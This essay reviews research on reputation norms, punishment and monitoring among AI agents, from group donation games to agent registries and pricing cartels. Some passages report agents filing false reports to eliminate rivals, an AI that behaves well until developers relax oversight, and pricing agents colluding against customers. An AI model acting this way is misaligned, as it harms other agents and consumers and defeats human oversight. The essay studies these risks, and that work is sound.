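A donor in a donation game can refuse one person without affecting anyone else, but withholding a contribution from a group also hurts its members in good standing. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines which norms can sustain cooperation under this constraint. In the main model, three players each decide whether to pay 1 into a pool, which is multiplied by a factor R between 1 and 3 and shared equally. Everyone agrees about reputations.

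With R = 2, three contributors earn 1 each. If one free-rides, it earns 1.33 and the other two earn 0.33 each. More generally, a free-rider among contributors earns 2R/3, while each member of a fully cooperative group earns R − 1, so free-riding earns more whenever R is below 3, unless others respond to it.

Observers consider the player's own label, the number of co-players in good standing and whether the player contributed. That makes 12 verdicts, and a strategy has to specify six actions, giving 262,144 combinations of norm and strategy. Wei and colleagues checked all of them and found 128 that were stable and highly cooperative even when R was low. All 128 norms share these verdicts:

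- If both co-players are good, contributing is good and withholding is bad, whatever the player's own label.
- If exactly one co-player is bad, a good player who withholds stays good.

Each of the remaining seven verdicts can be "good" or "bad", which gives 2⁷ = 128 norms. Under each norm's accompanying strategy, players contribute when both co-players are good, and good players withhold when exactly one is bad. Wei and colleagues summarise this as "all good, help; one bad, halt". With only two players, this principle reduces to the rules that the leading eight share. A similar search in groups of four produced the same principle.

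The rule is necessary for cooperation only in harder conditions, though they call it necessary in their abstract. With every error rate at 2%, they found 656 stable cooperative combinations at R = 2, and only the 128 remained at R = 1.1.

The case of one bad co-player matters more than the case of two because it is much more common. Suppose donors fail to contribute 2% of the time and observers wrongly assign a bad label 2% of the time, so that about 4% of players are bad. A player then meets exactly one bad co-player in about 7.7% of groups and two in about 0.16%. A rare free-rider nearly always meets two good players, each of whom sees one bad co-player. How observers judge players in groups with two bad co-players therefore hardly affects whether free-riding is advantageous, so selection does not determine that judgment.

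The rule harms bystanders because a single bad label in a group of three makes two players withhold. At these error rates, full cooperation in such a group loses about 3 × 2% + 2 × 2% = 10% of its value. The loss should grow with group size. If 4% of people are bad, a player in a group of ten has at least one bad co-player about 31% of the time.

Under 12 of the 128 versions, a population with many good labels stays cooperative, but one that falls below a tipping point ends up with almost everyone labelled bad. Recovery is then difficult because bad players can regain good standing only in groups with enough good players, which are now rare, or not at all. In the example that Wei and colleagues examined most closely, populations got stuck this way only when observers wrongly assigned bad labels more than about 20 times as often as good ones.

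### More punitive and still too forgiving

Wei and colleagues presented the 12 situations to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro between September and December 2025, asking each model 50 times whether the action was acceptable. They called the two actions X and Y to avoid loaded words. The basic prompt described the game and the players' labels. A second prompt added a summary of what the leading eight have in common. In a third, they told the models that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free-riding, and that withholding could sometimes be acceptable.

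With the basic prompt, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, as in image scoring. With either of the longer prompts, they were less likely to approve of contributing alongside bad players and more likely to approve of withholding from them. Wei and colleagues conclude that richer social information makes models more punitive, but that current models are too forgiving and may fail to prevent exploitation.

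The two statements are compatible because they concern different situations. The models became harsher mainly when both co-players were bad, a rare case where stability does not depend on the verdict. When exactly one was bad, they approved of a good player withholding cooperation in only a minority of runs. A population that judged this way would usually punish its own members for responding to a free-rider, which is the scoring dilemma again.

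"Richer information" here means advice about norms. All three prompts gave the same facts about the players, so the result does not show that agents become more punitive when they see more of each other's behavior.

The advice may also have been ambiguous in the case that matters, a group with one good and one bad co-player. According to the summary of the leading eight, withholding from a good recipient is wrong, but a good player may withhold from a bad one. These instructions conflict in a mixed group, so a model that condemned withholding there may have been following the first one to protect the good co-player. The models' judgments changed most when both co-players were bad and only the second instruction applied.

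The direction of the shift also seems to contradict Pires and colleagues, whose cooperation prompt moved models towards image scoring. The results probably differ because Wei and colleagues' prompt added that refusing can be justified, while Pires and colleagues' prompt stated only the goal. This explanation is a conjecture, since the two studies also used different models and games.

### Rules that agents write and rules that a search finds

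In those tests, the researchers suggested punishment and the models could only judge it. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) compared rules that agents adopted by vote with rules that an automated search found. All agents used GPT-OSS-120B and played in groups of six in three settings: a grid where teams gathered resources, a public goods game and a trading market. Every ten rounds, an overseer eliminated the weakest performer.

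In one condition, agents could propose rules every ten rounds and adopted them by majority vote without debate. In another, a language model repeatedly rewrote a set of rules and kept versions that raised a group score based mainly on output and survival. This search resembles Pacheco and colleagues' contests between tribes more than copying among individuals, because no agent has to gain from following the rules.

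For the public goods game, the search settled on telling everybody to contribute all 10 tokens and to punish a player who had contributed less by spending one token to remove three of theirs. None of the 30 groups that voted on their own rules proposed costly punishment. Niranjani and colleagues attribute this to self-governing agents' reluctance to punish their own members.

That explanation goes further than the evidence. Only ten of the 30 groups played the public goods game, the only setting with an explicit option to punish. Some agents proposed sanctions, including a 5% penalty for low contributions, but left it unclear who would enforce them. Agents also voted without discussion, so they had little opportunity to develop a proposal. The search, by contrast, used a prompt that explained why free-riding is profitable and what punishment costs.

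The evolved rules did best at the multiplier the search had optimised them for. Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier without changing the rules. The table shows the group score, which has a practical maximum of about 0.6.

| Pool multiplier | No rules | Rules by vote | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

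With a multiplier of 0.75, six players who each contribute 10 tokens get back 7.5 each, so contributing destroys value. The evolved rules still required contributions and punishment of those who held back. Agents who voted could see the new multiplier and adapted. The theory also allows a norm to enforce a wasteful practice as easily as a useful one. Punishment may not explain the advantage at a multiplier of 1.5, because the instruction to contribute everything could have raised the score by itself.

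### How severely to punish a false report

Enforcement also depends on the quality of its information, which agents can deliberately corrupt. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated marketing agents competing for votes, chatbots competing for users and fishing agents sharing a lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules. Half the agents in each population were bad actors. Some ran on a model the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, and others had prompts telling them to win at any cost or to abuse the reporting system.

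When every report led to the target's removal, bad actors filed false reports against competitors. Even the agents trained on unrelated bad advice did so in the marketing and chatbot settings, without being told to abuse reports. Compliant agents there disappeared almost as fast as rule-breakers.

Ye and Steinhardt then compared ways of handling reports:

- **Checking** uses a small language model to verify each report before removing the target.
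- **Backfire** also removes any agent whose report fails the check.
- **Reputation** gives each reporter a reliability score, which starts at 2/3 and depends on how many of its reports proved correct. A check takes place only when the scores of the reporters add up to at least 2/3.
- **Escalating reputation** gives each further false report more weight than the last, so an agent needs more correct reports to make up for it.

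If false reports count three times as much as correct ones, one false report under the escalating rule halves an agent's score to 1/3. To return to its starting score, the agent needs six correct reports after one false report, 18 after two, and 36 after three. Under the plain reputation rule, two correct reports always make up for each false one, so an agent can keep lying as long as it tells the truth often enough.

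The table shows how well each method removed rule-breakers without removing compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. The last column gives the worst result across all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor.

| Method | Chatbots, bad actors trained on bad advice | Chatbots, bad actors told to abuse reports | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
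| Checking | 1.89 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 0.72 |
| Reputation | 1.41 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| Escalating reputation | 2.39 | 1.83 | 1.77 |

Backfire, the method that punished false reporters most harshly, worked best when bad actors lied constantly, because each lie was likely to expose them. When good and bad reporters differed less, Backfire removed compliant agents for honest mistakes and for errors by the checker. Escalating reputation ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. It never removes an agent for a false report, but it ignores further reports from an agent that keeps filing false ones.

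## Would near-perfect monitoring among AI agents select for harsh norms?

Ye and Steinhardt's agents had to act on reports that might be false. Software agents also leave traces that people rarely do, such as messages, payments and signed requests, and a complete archive of these would expose many false reports. Some of the results so far suggest that agents living with such an archive would come to follow harsh norms. The argument has four premises:

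1. Other agents can see nearly everything an AI agent does, and see it accurately.
2. They all consult the same record, so they hold the same opinion of each agent.
3. When opinions are accurate and shared, strict norms resist invasion best, and forgiveness has no further use.
4. AI agents face selection like that in the models, so the most resistant norm spreads.

### What the records contain

Researchers have proposed verifiable identities for agents, identifiers for individual instances of a model, and logs that investigators can audit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, these ideas were still at an early stage, and it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

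ERC-8004 is a widely used standard for listing AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. Since January 2026, anyone has been able to register an agent there, and clients can rate it. Updated figures in *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) list 530,266 registrations by 1 September 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

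| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
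| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues treated reviewers as coordinated if the first money in their wallets came from the same source. Unrelated reviewers may sometimes share a source, so the test can overcount. Few ratings include evidence that the reviewer ever dealt with the agent. Owners cannot rate their own agents directly, but they can do so from a second wallet. The standard also sets almost no limits on rating values. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to about zero. The designers expected separate services to filter out bad reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

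Even with honest reviewers, the registry would record clients' opinions of agents rather than what the agents did. A company that runs its own marketplace sees the transactions and can check who its users are, so near-complete records are more plausible within one platform than across the open internet.

### Agents that can be copied, reset or renamed

Reputation also requires a lasting identity. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that developers can easily copy agents and may run an instance for only one task. Such an instance has no reason to protect its own reputation, so the reputation would have to belong to its operator.

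An identity can also outlast the agent behind it. According to *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), bad actors can avoid reputation systems by using cloned agents or swapping the model behind an agent. ERC-8004 identities are transferable, so a buyer can acquire someone else's good record. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an identity tie together the operator, software version, payment account, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour.

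Suppose that donors help newcomers and can see everything except whether an agent has changed its name. An agent that refuses to help saves 1 and loses its good label, but it can then register under a new name. If the new name costs less than 1, the agent earns more than a cooperator, however accurate the records are. Donors can prevent this by treating newcomers as bad until they have helped somebody, but each honest newcomer then misses out on an average of 5. This harshness towards strangers comes from poor information about identity, whereas the argument predicts that harshness comes from near-perfect monitoring.

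*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a related problem, in which a good reputation attracts business and so gives an agent more to steal. Suppose an agent earns a 5% fee on the money clients entrust to it, could steal 60% of that money, and would then have to spend 100 to re-enter the market. If clients entrust it with 100, it earns 5 from honest work and would lose 40 by stealing. If they entrust it with 1,000, it earns 50 from honest work and would gain 500 by stealing. In the second case, a deposit of 40% of the entrusted money, forfeited for misconduct, would cut the gain from theft to 100. Theft also sacrifices future income, so it pays only if the agent can rebuild its business quickly enough.

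Agents may also be able to hide parts of their record. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) finds that communities can still sustain some cooperation when members choose which past acts to disclose, as long as members' expected lifespans are neither very short nor very long.

### A shared log is not a shared verdict

Agents that read the same log may still form different opinions. The ERC-8004 registry stores ratings but no official score. A program that requests an agent's average has to choose which reviewers and kinds of rating to include, so two programs can get different averages from identical data. The ratings are also hard to compare. On Ethereum, those tagged "review" have a median of 4, but the middle half run from 4 to 86 because some reviewers score out of 5 and others out of 100. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the same agent's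 scores on different blockchains.

When agents read the same log but judge it separately, assessment is private, and even rare errors are enough to undo stern judging. With one misjudgement in a thousand, defectors overtake stern judges after about 550 acts each. An agent that handles 100 requests a day would reach that number in less than a week, so long-run results may apply to software agents quickly.

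Agents stop disagreeing if they all run the same fixed program on the same log from the same starting labels. If the program misjudges an act, they all share the mistake, and stern judging tolerates shared mistakes well. Pires and colleagues' simulations showed that giving every agent the same language model to judge with is not enough to prevent disagreement.

Occasional gossip lets stern judges keep defectors out, but high cooperation requires them to agree much more closely about reputations. A norm as strict as stern judging therefore depends on an institution that issues verdicts or a rule that everyone applies, and more complete logs provide neither.

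### Accuracy does not single out the strict norm

When opinions are accurate and shared, near-perfect observation does not select for either strict or merciful norms. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn from their own rewards in a donation game with public reputations. When agents nearly always know the recipient's label, all of the leading eight norms are stable as long as γ > c/b, where γ is the weight an agent gives to the next round's reward relative to the current one. In the running example, γ must exceed 0.2. Agents that began by always refusing to help learned to cooperate under each of the eight norms. Four of these norms approve of a good agent who helps a bad one, and the other four condemn it.

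Stern judging's main advantage, its resistance to unconditional helpers (ALLC), also shrinks as monitoring becomes more accurate, because the norm penalises them only while somebody is in bad standing. If observers mislabel one act in a thousand and nobody makes other mistakes, a single ALLC agent takes over a population of 100 stern judges about three quarters as often as a strategy that earned the same as they do. Accidental refusals would preserve the advantage, so stern judging resists unconditional helpers best when agents agree on reputations but still sometimes fail to help by mistake.

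It is also forgiving in one respect, since an offender regains its good label with its next correct act. Norms that withhold help for longer do worse among learning agents. Geng and colleagues found two cooperative equilibria in repeated play between two agents, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, which in the running example require γ above 0.2 and 0.25 respectively. Grim trigger became unstable when agents valued the future highly and rarely tried random moves, while win-stay, lose-shift remained stable and emerged reliably in simulations.

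Agents still need to forgive when records are nearly perfect. Suppose that agents refuse to help anyone with K recorded refusals, and that a share ε of helpful acts fail or are recorded wrongly. A well-meaning agent then reaches the limit after at most about K/ε acts. With a limit of 3 and one failure in a thousand, that is 3,000 acts. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, conclude that under any fixed limit, almost all members of a sufficiently long-lived population would end up with bad records. If records are permanent and complete, the limit therefore needs to rise with the length of the record, or old lapses need to stop counting.

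Logs might reduce the need for tolerance if they showed whether a refusal was intentional, as they did for the people in Rand and Fudenberg's experiment. But an agent's stated reasons may not help much. Tran and Yu (2026) found in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that most of the language-model agents that wrote about starting price wars never started one.

### Copying, training and choosing

In the evolutionary models, agents copy whoever earns more. AI agents change mainly because developers train them, replace them or rewrite their instructions.

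Training by reward resembles selection in some ways. Geng and colleagues prove that learned behaviour is stable if every action it prescribes is strictly the best one available, which is close to the test that Glynatsi and colleagues use for norms. But the agents in Geng and colleagues' work learn only how to act. The researchers supply the norm, so the learning process cannot replace a lenient norm with a strict one. In their simulations of image scoring, the agents could not help bad recipients, so they could not make the deviation that undermines that norm. When other agents learned to choose among whole strategies for repeated games, they moved from ALLD through tit for tat to generous tit for tat. They then cycled among generous cooperation, unconditional cooperation and the opposite of tit for tat, and cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout the cycle.

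Learners may also fail to discover that they should treat recipients differently according to reputation. Refusing someone changes an agent's reputation and therefore how third parties treat it much later, and ordinary training methods have difficulty linking the eventual loss to the refusal. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) placed a single learner among agents with a fixed norm, either simple standing or stern judging. Four standard methods produced learners that treated everybody alike whenever success required telling recipients apart. The paper's own method, which models how other agents respond to reputations and uses that model to calculate the effect of each act, reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Because the surrounding population's norm never changed, this shows that a learner can adapt to a strict norm, but not that strict norms prevail.

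Tran and Yu's experiment is more informative about punishment. They trained small language models, mostly one with 0.6 billion parameters, to set prices in a market with two sellers, where cooperating means keeping prices high. They then copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the other seller's behavior in the copy and the original.

| Rival during training | What the model learned | Response to a price cut |
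|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup over cost | None |
| A seller that copies the model's last price | To keep prices high | None |
| A seller that cheats by undercutting | To match the rival's cuts | Matches the cut |

The models never learned to start a price war, although it would have deterred the cheating rival and been profitable. They rarely tried one, so training had little to reward. Forcing price wars during training taught the models to use them, but in three of four runs only in situations like those where they had been forced. Simpler learners that try every action did discover price wars, but slowly. Matching a rival's price cuts was also an imperfect deterrent, because sellers could still profit from cuts of up to 5%, and only four of nine training runs produced agents that made a 10% cut unprofitable.

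These sellers could see each other's prices perfectly, yet training led to proportionate retaliation at most. The result comes from very small models in one kind of market, but it suggests that agents may not learn harsh punishment even when it would be stable and profitable, because they have to try it before reward can reinforce it.

Customers and developers exert a different kind of pressure. In Gatta and colleagues' model, business flows to agents with good and well-established reputations, so customers reward good service to themselves. This gives them no reason to prefer agents that refuse to deal with those who have wronged other agents. Developers can change thousands of copies of an agent at once, so a rare deviant hardly matters. Competition between companies' fleets would then look more like the contests between tribes in which stern judging did best. That would support the argument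 for harsh norms if the agents within each fleet shared their opinions, but the analogy has not been tested directly.

### Would cheap monitoring favour trust instead?

In Michel-Mata and colleagues' simulations, rarer errors led to stricter thresholds. One could predict the opposite, that agents who can easily check on one another will become more tolerant or check less often. Accuracy does make tolerance safer, since generous scoring can then forgive slightly more refusals, but this higher limit does not mean that agents will forgive more.

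The case for less checking is weaker. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring. In its repeated games, mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1 per round, and checking whether a partner cooperated subtracts a fixed amount. A trusting player starts with tit for tat, checking every round. Once it has seen three more cooperative moves than refusals, it cooperates unconditionally and checks only a quarter of the time. If it catches a refusal, it returns to tit for tat permanently.

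When each check deducts 0.25 from a player's payoff and games last 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 0.75 per round and two trusting players about 0.93. Without the deduction, both pairs earn 1, so trust saves nothing. Trust also lets a player that cooperates until it is trusted and then always refuses go undetected for about four rounds on average. In the simulations, trusting players accordingly gained ground on tit for tat as the deduction grew. Perret and colleagues liken the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight.

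Trusting players have an advantage when partners make mistakes, because they miss many accidental refusals and so avoid feuds. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding trust-based strategies raised cooperation most when errors occurred 2–3% of the time. But those simulations also assumed a checking cost of 0.25. A player that sees everything without that cost can avoid the same feuds by forgiving, and it doesn't leave itself open to exploiters.

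Checking what other agents did may still take a lot of work even when logs are complete. Perret and colleagues distinguish observing an act from knowing whether it was cooperative. A buyer can see that a parcel arrived and still need an hour to find out whether the goods are genuine, and language models make convincing fake reviews easier to write. If logging becomes nearly effortless but evaluation does not, agents may check less even though they could look up every act.

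The two predictions therefore apply under different conditions:

| What selection should favour | When |
|---|---|
| Condemning those who help bad agents | Everybody uses one verdict, new names are expensive, and accidents still put some agents in bad standing |
| Tolerating lapses | Accidents happen, records are long, and help is worth much more than it costs, especially if agents judge separately |
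| Checking less | Judging an act takes effort and most partners are reliable |
| No norm in particular | Opinions agree, and both accidents and misjudgements have almost disappeared |

### What selection leaves open

A norm's survival is little evidence that it is good. Boyd and Richerson point out that punishment can stabilise "anything else" as well as cooperation, and that includes a norm against mercy. In a population made up of stern judges, agents get bad labels only through accidents or misjudgements. The norm then condemns agents for helping those who meant no harm, and this condemnation is part of what keeps it stable.

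The models also include only the players' payoffs. Suppose that each act of help gives the recipient 5, takes 1 from the donor and takes 6 from an outsider. Two agents who help each other still earn 4 each, and every condition for stability still holds, but each act lowers the total payoff, including the outsider's, by 2.

Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the choline chloride cartel, in which European producers agreed to leave the North American market and North American producers agreed to leave Europe. Each side's restraint was a favour to the other, but their customers lost the benefit of competition. Tran and Yu warn that prices alone do not reveal such an arrangement. Pairs of their agents earned the same cartel profits whether or not either agent would punish a price cut. The difference matters because a cartel enforced by punishment needs a different remedy from high prices that persist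 because agents misread the market.

Better information can add to the harm. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model of pricing algorithms, a more accurate algorithm lowers consumers' expected surplus whenever it would do so under a monopoly. But uneven information can protect consumers. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a pricing agent with worse market data cannot reliably detect cheating, so its threat to punish is not credible and collusion requires more patience. A complete record open to every agent would remove that obstacle, at least in cartels that fix prices rather than divide up markets.
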